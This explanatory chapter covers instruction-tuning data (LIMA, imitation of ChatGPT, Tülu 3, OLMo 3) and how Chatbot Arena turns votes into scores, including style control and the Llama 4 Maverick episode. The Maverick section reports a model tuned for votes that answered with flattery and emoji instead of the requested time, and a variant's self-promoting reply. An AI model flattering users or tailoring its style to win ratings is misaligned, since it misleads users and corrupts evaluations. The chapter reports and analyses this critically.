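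GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd workers', which suggests that an LLM judge would not have exposed the problem either. More imitation data barely raised the ratings, but a larger base model raised both the ratings and the test scores.

The copies did inherit ChatGPT's way of declining requests, which developers might want because it made the copies' text less toxic as training went on. Gudibande and colleagues therefore see imitation as a good way to avoid paying for demonstrations when the base model is already strong.

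### LIMA: a thousand chosen examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a strong base model, the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, on only 1,000 examples, with no preference tuning. They wrote 200 of the examples and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The rest came from the web: 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 stories and poems from a Reddit forum.

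LIMA relied partly on user votes to select its examples. The team took high-scoring questions from Stack Exchange and used the top answer if its score was at least 10. It then removed answers that were too short, too long or in the first person. The most popular replies on Reddit were often jokes or trolling, so the team chose those examples by hand. Upvotes were a less reliable sign of a helpful answer on Reddit than on Stack Exchange, probably because people visit the two sites for different things.

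Crowd workers compared LIMA with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged its answer equal or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, 58 per cent with Google's Bard, and 65 per cent with text-davinci-003. These figures include ties, so raters preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57 per cent of comparisons. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a 65-billion-parameter model that Zhou and colleagues had trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. This suggests that a few good examples can be more effective than many mediocre ones, but length may account for part of the result. LIMA's training answers were hundreds of tokens long, and those from wikiHow were often well over a thousand, while Alpaca's came from a model that gave short answers.

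Separate experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model tested what mattered in the data, with ChatGPT grading helpfulness from 1 to 6:

- Filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by about half a point.
- Stack Exchange, with its varied questions, produced better results than wikiHow, where every prompt asks how to do something. The two sites differ in other ways too, as the researchers acknowledge.
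- Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold made no clear difference.

Small additions could still change behaviour a great deal. LIMA's 1,000 examples each contained only one exchange, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns across ten live test conversations. The researchers added 30 dialogues and trained again from the base model. The new version failed in 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 per cent.

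### Does tuning teach only format?

Zhou and colleagues used these results to support their *superficial alignment hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, the next-token training that produces a base model, and tuning teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for tuning.

Gudibande and colleagues also conclude that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining and that tuning helps the model draw on them. But their imitation study weakens the evidence for LIMA's quality, because LIMA's high marks came from the same kind of crowd judgement that had failed to notice the imitation models' errors. Fluent answers can easily contain mistakes. In one of LIMA's sample conversations, the model correctly mentioned Neil Armstrong's first step on the Moon, but a few turns later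 it wrote a story in which Buzz Aldrin stepped out first and Armstrong followed. The raters' approval of LIMA's answers is therefore good evidence that an assistant's manner is easy to teach, but much weaker evidence that the model knew as much as its rivals.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) questions the hypothesis itself. It objects that success with a few examples, or with a well-chosen prompt and no training, shows only that superficial methods can partly work, not how much of what ordinary tuning does is superficial. LIMA's test of quantity was similarly limited. It added answers from a single website and judged general helpfulness, so it could not have shown whether 100,000 worked solutions would make a model better at mathematics.

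*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) finds the hypothesis too vague to settle, because its defenders leave "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" undefined. They also rely on three observations, each of which could be true without the others: tuning needs few examples, it can work by changing few parameters, and a prompt alone can sometimes replace it. The paper proposes a definition from algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that does a job.

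The strong form of the hypothesis therefore remains unproven. The narrower claim that a capable base model needs few examples to behave like an assistant has good support from LIMA, Self-Instruct's faulty data, and the models mentioned earlier that learned to follow instructions from answers alone.

### Facts that the base model does not know

If tuning mainly teaches a model to use what it has already learned, then examples that contain unfamiliar facts may teach it to guess. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a training example names the architect of an obscure building, and the base model gives that name a probability of 0.001. The loss on the name is 6.9, compared with 0.5 for a name with a probability of 0.6. Training reduces the larger loss by making the model produce a name that nothing in its earlier training supports. Gudibande and colleagues warned in 2023 that imitating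 a model with more knowledge might train a weaker one to guess.

Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea with factual questions that the model had to answer from memory, varying the share of training examples whose facts were new to it. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than the familiar ones. Its tendency to give false answers to other questions, including ones it had the knowledge to answer, rose in proportion to the number of new facts it learned.

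Because models learn unfamiliar facts slowly, a developer who stops training early may avoid most of the harm. InstructGPT and LIMA were both trained for many passes over their demonstrations because people preferred the results, but this gives a model more time to absorb any unfamiliar facts. The risk also depends on which model is trained on which data, since a fact that a 65-billion-parameter model knows may be new to one with 7 billion parameters. Answers copied from a much stronger model are therefore a likely source of trouble. *Gradual Learning* (2024) describes related work in which training on facts that a model probably already knew gave better accuracy than training on everything.

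Later research has looked for the mechanism. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), one earlier study found that a tuned model answers unfamiliar questions in the way its training data answered unfamiliar examples. If those answers all gave a confident name or date, the model will tend to give one too, and if they were "I don't know", it should learn to answer that way instead. Another study found that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts, so a name from one training example may turn up as the answer to a different question. The 2025 paper notes that most of this work mixed several types of fact and tested only question answering. Its own experiments separate the types and add other tasks.

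### Tülu 3 and OLMo 3: mixtures built by skill

By late 2024, open projects were using far more than 1,000 examples. That November, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, released Tülu 3, a set of tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, along with the data and code that produced them. The instruction data has about 939,000 examples. To choose them, Ai2 decided which skills the model should have, then found or generated data for each one.

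| Skill | Examples | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,000 | Problems generated for Tülu 3 and two public collections |
| Programming | 142,000 | Evol CodeAlpaca and generated Python tasks |
| General conversation | 117,000 | WildChat (people's conversations with GPT-4), with smaller sets written by people |
| Safety and refusals | 111,000 | WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix and CoCoNot |
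| Knowledge, scientific text and tables | 105,000 | FLAN v2, SciRIFF and TableGPT |
| Many languages | 100,000 | Aya |
| Exact constraints, such as a word limit | 30,000 | Generated for Tülu 3 |

Most of the earlier approaches reappear in this mixture. FLAN v2 extends the rewritten datasets of 2021, and Evol CodeAlpaca descends from an attempt to apply Alpaca's method to programming. WildChat, like ShareGPT, supplies real prompts with an OpenAI model's answers. Generated problems can easily resemble one another. Self-Instruct had reduced this by filtering out those with similar wording. Ai2 instead gave the generating model a description of a different imaginary person each time and asked for a problem to suit that person. It also removed prompts that overlapped with the tests it planned to use, because otherwise a high score might only mean that the model had seen the questions.

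Zhou and colleagues wanted LIMA to answer helpfully in a consistent style, and a small set of examples was enough for that. Ai2 wanted both that and higher scores on particular skills from Tülu 3, and more than a third of its examples are devoted to mathematics.

Ai2 then applied the recipe to base models of its own. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how it adopted Tülu 3's practices with an emphasis on data whose licences allow wide reuse. For OLMo 3, released later in 2025, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports several changes to the instruction set:

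- Ai2 added examples of function calling, in which the model asks other software to do something, such as run a search. It also added prompts on science and on following precise instructions, and more conversations from WildChat.
- It replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from the newer GPT-4.1.
- Where examples included a written-out chain of reasoning before the answer, it removed the reasoning, since this version of the model was meant to answer directly.
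- It started instruction tuning from OLMo 3 Think, a version that Ai2 had already tuned to reason at length, instead of from the base model.

The last change improved the finished assistant significantly, so something learned in one round of tuning carried over to a model that answers in a different format. This is some evidence against the view that tuning teaches little besides format. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the extra round only made existing abilities easier to use, and without an agreed definition of "capability" we can't tell from this result which reading is right.

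Replacing the old answers with a new teacher's brings in that teacher's style as well as its knowledge. The imitation study suggests that style is easier to copy than knowledge, so changing teachers to improve accuracy can also change an assistant's tone. Because Ai2 publishes intermediate checkpoints, other researchers have since measured sycophancy after each stage of training.

### Where a model's statements about itself come from

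A language model has no built-in record of who made it, so what it says about its maker depends on its training data. Conversations copied from ChatGPT may include replies such as "I am a language model trained by OpenAI". A model tuned on enough such replies can claim to be ChatGPT, even if another developer trained it. LMSYS warned that Vicuna might not identify itself accurately, but did not say why.

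Human-written text can have a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues had removed first-person answers from their Stack Exchange data, but LIMA still generated the sentence "I have used Benadryl (diphenhydramine) to quiet dogs before" in reply to a user who wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog. The model had no such experience, but people who give this kind of advice online often begin with their own.

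Developers can filter out misleading statements or add correct ones. Tülu 3's mixture contains 24 prompts about the model, with answers written by Ai2. Each appears ten times, so together they make up 240 of the 939,000 examples. One of Ai2's examples for OLMo 2 opens with a system message that gives the model's name, maker and knowledge cutoff date. The user then says, "Tell me about yourself", and the approved answer describes a chatbot created by Ai2.

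These examples also set how highly the model speaks of itself. In Ai2's *Tulu 3 Datasets*, the answer to "Can you replace Google?" is that the model probably couldn't, followed by a list of some of Google's many services and a description of more modest tasks the model can help with. If Ai2 had instead written that the model was better than any search engine, training would have made that claim more likely in the same way. Another answer, about how the model is trained, refers users to a paper from June 2023, more than a year older than Tülu 3. A model that has learned this example can keep giving the old reference until someone corrects the file and retrains the model.

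## Chatbot Arena: how visitors' votes become scores

LMSYS opened Chatbot Arena in April 2023. Its votes come from unpaid visitors, not from hired labellers or crowd workers. The site asks visitors to compare answers instead of scoring each one because it is hard to get so many different people to apply the same scoring scheme, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024).

### From a prompt to a vote

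Suppose a visitor types the Great Wall question. The site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation with both, though conversations in early data averaged only 1.3 turns. The visitor then picks the better answer, declares a tie, or votes that both are bad. Only after the vote does the site reveal which models wrote the answers. LMArena, as the company called itself in 2025, also lets people chat with models they pick by name, but votes in those modes do not affect the leaderboard.

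Arena tries to exclude battles in which the visitor could have known which model was which. An answer such as "I am a chatbot created by Ai2" would reveal this, so the site at first filtered out conversations containing names such as GPT, Claude or OpenAI. Since July 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it has used a language model to detect prompts meant to expose a model's identity, such as "What is your name?" Such prompts account for less than 4 per cent of votes. Arena also limits how many battles it keeps for each of the most common prompts, which removes about 10 per cent of votes.

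Chiang and colleagues also developed a test for unusual voters. It compares each vote a person casts with earlier votes on the same two models and adds up the evidence that the person is voting differently from everyone else. They tried it on 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of the suspicious users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. Other researchers have studied manipulation, in which people vote to move a particular model up or down the ranking.

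### Which models meet

Fifty models make 1,225 possible pairs, and many of those match-ups would be so one-sided that another vote would add little. Chiang and colleagues therefore proposed choosing each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the uncertainty about it:

P(pair) ∝ √(v/n) − √(v/(n+1))

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has and v is the estimated variance of its results. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 10 votes is about 30 times as likely to be chosen as one with 100. In a simulation based on past votes, this rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate win rates as precisely as random pairing did with 6,800. The reduction was much smaller for the models' overall scores, which took 16,400 votes instead of 17,200.

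LMArena says it also shows new models more often, to collect votes on them quickly, and top-ranked models more often, because visitors want to try them. To stop frequent match-ups from dominating the scores, it weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often that pair of models meets, so ten battles between a common pair can count for as much as one between a rare pair.

### From votes to scores

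Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to its votes, with a score for each language model instead of each answer. A program searches for the scores that best predict all the weighted votes. Two language models that were never paired can still be compared through opponents they share.

The leaderboard shows these scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. One point on the Bradley–Terry scale becomes 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points, so the expected win rate is

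P(win) = 1/(1+10^(−lead/400))

A lead of 10 points corresponds to winning 51 per cent of battles, 50 points to 57 per cent, 100 points to 64 per cent, 200 points to 76 per cent and 400 points to 91 per cent. Two models can therefore rank several places apart even though visitors would choose each almost equally often.

The formula gives each model a single strength, but a model's advantage varies with the subject. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge answers by GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat to 30 prompts on each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97 per cent of the time on programming games in Python and 53 per cent on film recommendations. If more programmers visited the site, GPT-4's lead would grow even if neither model changed.

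Every score also has a margin of error. If a model has met equally strong opponents 8,000 times, and their scores are known exactly, its 95 per cent confidence interval extends roughly 8 points either side of its score. Models had about 8,000 votes each on average in January 2024. Until July 2025, Arena estimated the intervals by resampling the votes many times and recalculating the scores each time. It now uses a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computation.

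A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Suppose three models score 1300, 1292 and 1280, each with an interval of plus or minus 5 points. The top two models' intervals overlap, so both have rank 1. The third model's interval ends at 1285, below both of the others, so it has rank 3.

### Who votes, and on what

By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average. English accounted for 77 per cent of the conversations and Chinese for 5 per cent, and no other language reached 2 per cent. Chiang and colleagues expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, which would make them a poor sample of people who use chatbots at work.

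A program sorted the prompts into 600 topics, including poetry, mathematics and medical questions, and the largest topic made up only 1 per cent of the total. The prompts averaged 95 tokens, compared with 19 in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. LMArena says around 70 per cent of each month's prompts are new and argues that developers cannot predict what their models will be asked. That makes it difficult to prepare particular answers, but developers can still learn what kind of answer visitors tend to like.

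### What a vote cannot record

A visitor who believes the Great Wall myth may vote for the flattering answer B, and the site does not separately record that B was wrong. To test how often visitors miss such errors, Chiang and colleagues took 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models and asked Berkeley graduate students to judge the answers again without seeing the models' names. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

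The students agreed with the visitors in 73 to 83 per cent of cases. They agreed with each other in 90 per cent of cases when the weaker model was Llama-2-13b and 79 per cent when it was GPT-3.5-Turbo. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between these rates to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The Llama battles support this explanation more clearly, because in the GPT-3.5 battles one student agreed with the visitors more often than with the other student.

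Such errors can shrink the gap between two models' scores. Visitors preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13b in 81 per cent of battles, while the students preferred it in 89 and 87 per cent. On the Elo scale, the visitors' votes correspond to a lead of about 250 points and the students' to leads of about 370 and 330. The visitors still picked the right winner overall, but similar errors could more easily change the order of closely matched models.

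Arena scores also don't measure whether either answer was good enough. They depend only on the gaps between models, so a vote of "both are bad" cannot lower both scores. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent.

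The rise remained after Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. It also appeared when they followed the same voters over time, using a code derived from the network address. Several people can share an address, and the data had no prompt text, so these checks could have missed some change in who was asking or what they asked. Even so, the most likely explanation is that better models raised people's standards.

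Comparisons were more stable. Among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the share won by the stronger model showed no trend. For developers who train on human feedback, a "bad" rating from 2024 may describe an answer that a voter would have accepted in 2023, but "A is better than B" is more likely to keep its meaning.

### The released conversations and votes

Before using the site, visitors accept terms that allow the public release of their data. The main collections serve different purposes:

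- LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations but no votes. Its answers could supply examples for instruction tuning, but it has no preference pairs.
- The August 2024 battle log covers almost 1.8 million battles, with the two models, the vote, the time, the language, the length of the answers and several labels for the prompt. Anyone can use it to recalculate the leaderboard. It contains no prompts or answers, so nobody can train a reward model on it.
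- A later dataset, arena-human-preference-140k, covers about 140,000 text battles. A developer who publishes as ascl1u used it to analyse which features help a model win.

Even if a visitor consents to others using a conversation, model makers can set their own terms for the use of their models' answers, as OpenAI did in Alpaca's case. A developer who wants to train on Arena conversations therefore has to consider those terms as well as the dataset's licence.

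LMArena shares a percentage of its data with the companies whose models it tests, to help them improve those models. Visitors' votes can therefore help train models as well as rank them.

### Style control

By August 2024, many people were asking why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tested whether longer answers and more formatting were responsible. It added four features to the Bradley–Terry calculation: length in tokens and the number of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. The probability of a win becomes

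P(left model wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ · z)

where β is a model's score, σ is the same function as in the reward model's loss, z lists the differences in style between the two answers, and γ contains the weight of each difference. For length, z starts as

(length_left − length_right) / (length_left + length_right)

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, though the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS then rescaled each feature to make the weights comparable.

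The calculation estimates β and γ together. It can separate a model's strength from its wordiness because the same model writes longer answers in some battles than in others. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer than its opponent's, the calculation attributes that part of its success to length.

| Feature | Weight with all four features | Weight with formatting only | Weight with length only |
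|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

Length matters most. If two models are equally strong and one answer is longer by one unit on the rescaled measure, the longer answer has a 56 per cent chance of winning, as it would with a lead of 43 Elo points. One more unit of lists raises the chance to only 51 per cent. Formatting has more weight when the calculation leaves out length, probably because longer answers tend to contain more formatting.

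The next table shows how controlling for all four features changed some models' ranks overall and on a set of hard prompts.

| Model | Overall: before | Overall: after | Hard prompts: before | Hard prompts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
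| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

The two small models fell furthest, so much of their apparent strength had come from style. ChatGPT-4o-latest was first in both lists. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change and it gained only one place on hard prompts.

### Sentiment and emoji

In April 2025, Arena's researchers noticed that newer models were writing more emotionally and asked whether this won votes. For LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, they used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the tone of each model's replies on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. They then added tone and the number of emoji to the regression.

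| Feature | Weight alongside length and formatting | Weight without them |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |

Warmer responses tended to win, but emoji made almost no difference once the calculation included tone. Length still had by far the largest weight, at 0.238. According to Arena, xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in rank when the calculation included these features, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 rose.

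The researchers also counted how often each tone beat the others. Very positive answers won 64 per cent of the time against neutral ones and 78 per cent against negative ones. These figures are not adjusted for which model wrote each answer, so if stronger models also write more warmly, part of the advantage comes from their strength. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect this comes from requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants a harsh reply.

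The published example of a very negative reply shows that a plain correction can receive the same label as hostility. Asked when Egypt crossed the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, the model correctly answers that it never did and that the question makes no sense. The example of a negative reply gets a simple puzzle wrong, concluding that a girl has seven sisters when she has one. Voters who rejected it might have minded the error more than the tone.

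### What the controls miss

Both sets of weights come from ordinary battles, in which researchers did not vary one feature while holding the rest fixed. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question where a step-by-step explanation makes the answer both longer and better. Style control may then credit length for some of the improvement that came from the explanation. It can therefore underrate a thorough model, although scores without it can overrate a wordy one.

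The regression also gives each feature, such as length, a single weight for all prompts, even though a visitor may like a long answer when asking for an essay and find one tiresome when asking for a capital city.

The regression omits other influences on voters, including a reply's confidence, its claims about the model's own quality, and its agreement with the user. It therefore doesn't measure how often Arena votes favour agreement. The tone labels probably capture some flattery, since the example of a very positive reply begins by calling the question "delightful". But a reply such as "Yes, the Great Wall is visible from the Moon" could be labelled neutral even though it confirms a false belief.

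The controls adjust the scores but not the votes. A developer who trains a reward model on those votes will also train it to prefer longer answers, unless they correct for length separately.

### From student project to company

Arena began as a project by students at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in 2025. It raised $100 million that May, according to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*. In September it began selling AI laboratories and other businesses evaluations of how models perform for users in fields such as software, law and medicine. When LMArena (2026) announced another $150 million in January, it named OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models it ranks, among the companies it worked with.

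In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported annualized revenue of $100 million in June 2026, up from $30 million the previous December. He also reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. That is about one vote for every nine conversations, though some conversations took place in modes that do not count towards the leaderboard. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, points out that customers pay for what they use and have not committed to recurring payments, so the annualized figure depends on them continuing to use the service at the same rate.

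Arena had also launched Agent Mode about a month earlier. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, often with other software. According to Angelopoulos, Agent Mode measures whether agents complete their tasks and how often they make things up. He said it was already handling more than 5 million turns a month. These measures could reveal failures that voters comparing two finished answers would miss.

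*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Arena raised a further $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Arena released an alignment ranking at the same time. According to Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones*, it ranks models by problems such as unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task. OpenAI's models led the preliminary list.

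### Can Arena be independent of its customers?

TechCrunch's headline, *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*, sums up the worry about conflicts of interest. Arena's named investors are mostly venture funds, along with the University of California's investment office and the investment arms of Salesforce and Dell. The laboratories it ranks fund it by paying for evaluations. A laboratory that dislikes its rank could take that business elsewhere, which gives Arena a reason to keep its largest customers happy.

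LMArena responds that visitors decide the ranking. It says it treats all models the same in evaluation, ranks only those available to the public, and publishes the score of every model that a company eventually releases. Its founders call this structural neutrality, and in October the company presented itself as the neutral third party that AI needs. It has published its methods and enough data for outsiders to check some of its results. However, the August 2024 log predates the paid service by a year, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether customers are now treated differently.

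Anonymous voting makes it difficult for Arena to favour a customer in a single battle. But Arena still chooses which models to show more often, which votes to discard and which features to control for. Style control alone moved Grok-2 mini, made by xAI, from 6th place to 18th. This shows how much a customer could gain or lose from such a choice, though the change predates the paid service and is not evidence of favouritism. Arena also decides what companies may test before release, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that undisclosed private testing has already given some of them an advantage.

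## Llama 4 and the leaderboard: choosing and tuning models to win votes

In early April 2025, Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. An experimental version of one of them, Maverick, entered Arena's leaderboard in second place. It was listed as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental and was a different model from the Maverick that people could download.

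### The Maverick that visitors voted for

On 8 April, LMArena responded to questions about the entry in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. LMArena said that the experimental Maverick was customized "to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. It also said that Meta's reading of the site's policy did not match what LMArena expected from model makers. LMArena published more than 2,000 battle results, said it would add the downloadable version to the site, and announced changes to its rules.

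Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings and training data to AI developers, later published one of the experimental model's answers. A user had asked what time it was, and the model replied with bold text, emoji and paragraphs of praise for the user, but didn't answer the question. One answer picked by a critic doesn't show how the model usually wrote. But the model also fell in LMArena's ranking when the calculation adjusted for tone and emoji, which suggests that this style was common in its answers.

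Meta had also tested other models on Arena under code names, and researchers recorded some of their answers when asking them to identify themselves. In one of their two prompts, the researchers told the model to give only its name and who trained it. Most of Meta's models replied in a few words, such as "Llama, trained by Meta." A variant called Spider began one reply by calling the question refreshingly direct, gave its name and maker, promised "No fluff", and then added a long paragraph about its training data and computing power. The reply was both flattering and self-promoting. Spider was only one variant, though, and the model Meta finally entered may have had a different style.

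### An audit by a competitor

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Arena by Singh, Nan and colleagues, covers about 2 million battles and 243 public models from 42 providers. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which makes models that compete on the leaderboard. They say the project began after one of Cohere's open-weight models seemed to appear in fewer battles than commercial ones. When they asked the organisers about this in November 2024, they learned that some companies were testing several unreleased versions at a time.

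LMArena removes battles with unreleased models from the data it publishes. To find these models, the team wrote a program that collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, about 150 a day. The program asked the models to identify themselves. This question also caused LMArena to discard the battle, so the program should not have affected the scores.

A model can misidentify its maker, as with assistants trained on ChatGPT's conversations. Several of LMArena's own test models named OpenAI or Google as their maker, so the researchers had to reassign them. Fourteen other models gave no usable answer. The evidence that certain models were Meta's is mostly stronger. Kronus identified itself as Meta's 73 times, though Unicorn-engine-4 did so only once.

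The program found 27 private models from Meta on the main leaderboard, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon, and one each from xAI and Reka, a small start-up. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models that process images. These counts probably miss some models, because the program had only a small sample of battles. They also depend on the period sampled, which ended just before the Llama 4 release. Some of Meta's variants may have been candidates for models other than Maverick.

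LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* does not dispute the number 27 but rejects the charge of favouritism. The company says any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for, and large laboratories test more because they build more. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Cohere says it had never tested private variants before this period and did so only to measure the benefit.

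The audit found no private models from academic laboratories, and the researchers inferred that only some providers knew about the option. LMArena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and promised to state explicitly that everyone could test several variants, so the earlier wording had probably not made this obvious. Providers used private testing unequally, but the evidence does not show that LMArena refused anyone who asked.

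### The luck of the best of 27

Choosing the highest of many scores makes a model look better than it is, even if all the candidates are identical. Suppose Meta's 27 variants were equally strong and each one's score had a standard error of 10 points, which is roughly what 1,200 votes would give. By chance, the highest of the 27 scores would be on average 2.0 standard errors too high, so the chosen variant would appear 20 points better than it was.

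For N identical variants, the average excess is

σ_noise · m(N)

where σ_noise is the standard error and m(N) is the average highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution. This is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* replaces m(N) with a simpler formula, √(2 ln N), which overestimates for numbers of this size and would give 26 points here instead of 20. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the simpler formula gives an excess of 17.7 points, while the exact average gives about 14. LMArena puts the effect at about 11, so the two sides' estimates of the effect of luck alone are not far apart.

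A 20-point lead over another model raises the expected win rate against it only from 50 to 53 per cent, but can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard. To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling LMArena they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the first version of the paper omitted them. The latest version includes the intervals, which are roughly 20 points either side.

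LMArena is right that the gap was ordinary noise, and a company exploits that noise when it publishes only the higher score. But one pair of models isn't enough to estimate how large the advantage usually is.

### When the variants differ

Companies usually test variants that differ, because they have trained them with different data or settings. If their true scores have a standard deviation of σ_true, the measured scores have a standard deviation of

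σ_total = √(σ_true² + σ_noise²)

and the highest of N is on average σ_total · m(N) above the average variant. Part of this lead is real and part is luck, in the proportion σ_true² to σ_noise². The table shows both parts for 27 variants with a standard error of 10 points.

| Standard deviation of true scores | Winner's average lead over the average variant | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
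| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* treats the whole lead as bias. But in the bottom row, four-fifths of the lead would remain no matter how many people voted, because visitors prefer that variant. LMArena argues that finding such a model is useful, since a good benchmark should help a developer choose its best one. This defence is fair if voters choose better answers, but if the variants differ mainly in the length or warmth of their answers, the developer is choosing the style that wins the most votes.

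The dispute over the size of the effect is mostly about σ_true. According to LMArena, the first version of the paper claimed a gain of 100 points or more, based on a simulation whose spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily. The latest version's main text gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, although a summary box still has the older figure of 100 points from ten. A 50-point gain from 20 variants requires their measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. The researchers had no access to the private scores of Meta's variants, so they could not check whether the scores varied that much.

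In their second test on the site, they submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B. The versions had done best on different benchmarks, and both were candidates for release. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. The intervals overlap slightly, so chance may account for some of the 38-point gap. If the rest is real, two final candidates from one developer can differ enough for the choice between them to matter.

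Unequal use of private testing can also change which company ranks higher. In one of the researchers' simulations, a provider with slightly weaker models on average outranked a stronger provider by testing several models and publishing the best, while the stronger provider submitted only one. The researchers think this could help explain why the top of the leaderboard changed so quickly. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI on 20 November, and Google again with another model on 21 November. These changes are consistent with parallel testing, but they don't show how much either company gained from it.

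### What fresh votes correct

LMArena's main answer is that the effect of luck disappears as new votes arrive after a model's release. This is correct for the last column of the table, because the new voters had no part in choosing the winner. If LMArena keeps the old votes, a 20-point excess based on 1,200 votes shrinks to about 7.5 points after 2,000 new votes and to 2 points after 10,800. If it discards them, the new score has no such excess from the start.

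However, the correction comes after the announcement. LMArena explained that it used to publish a tested model's score once the model had received 2,000 votes, counted from the beginning of testing. A company could therefore launch a model with a rank based entirely on the votes it had used to choose that model. In its reply, LMArena promised to mark such scores as provisional until another 2,000 votes came in, if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel.

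New votes don't remove the part of a lead that reflects voters' real preference, whether they prefer the model for better answers or a more popular style. More votes on the experimental Maverick would also not have shown a developer how visitors would judge the version available for download, because that was a different model.

### Who receives the battles and the prompts

Private testing also gives a company more of the prompts that visitors type. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent when it went from one variant to three. A company that hosts its own model receives every prompt sent to that model. If someone else hosts the model, the developer may have to rely on public data or ask Arena for a sample, which the policy at the time limited to 20 per cent.

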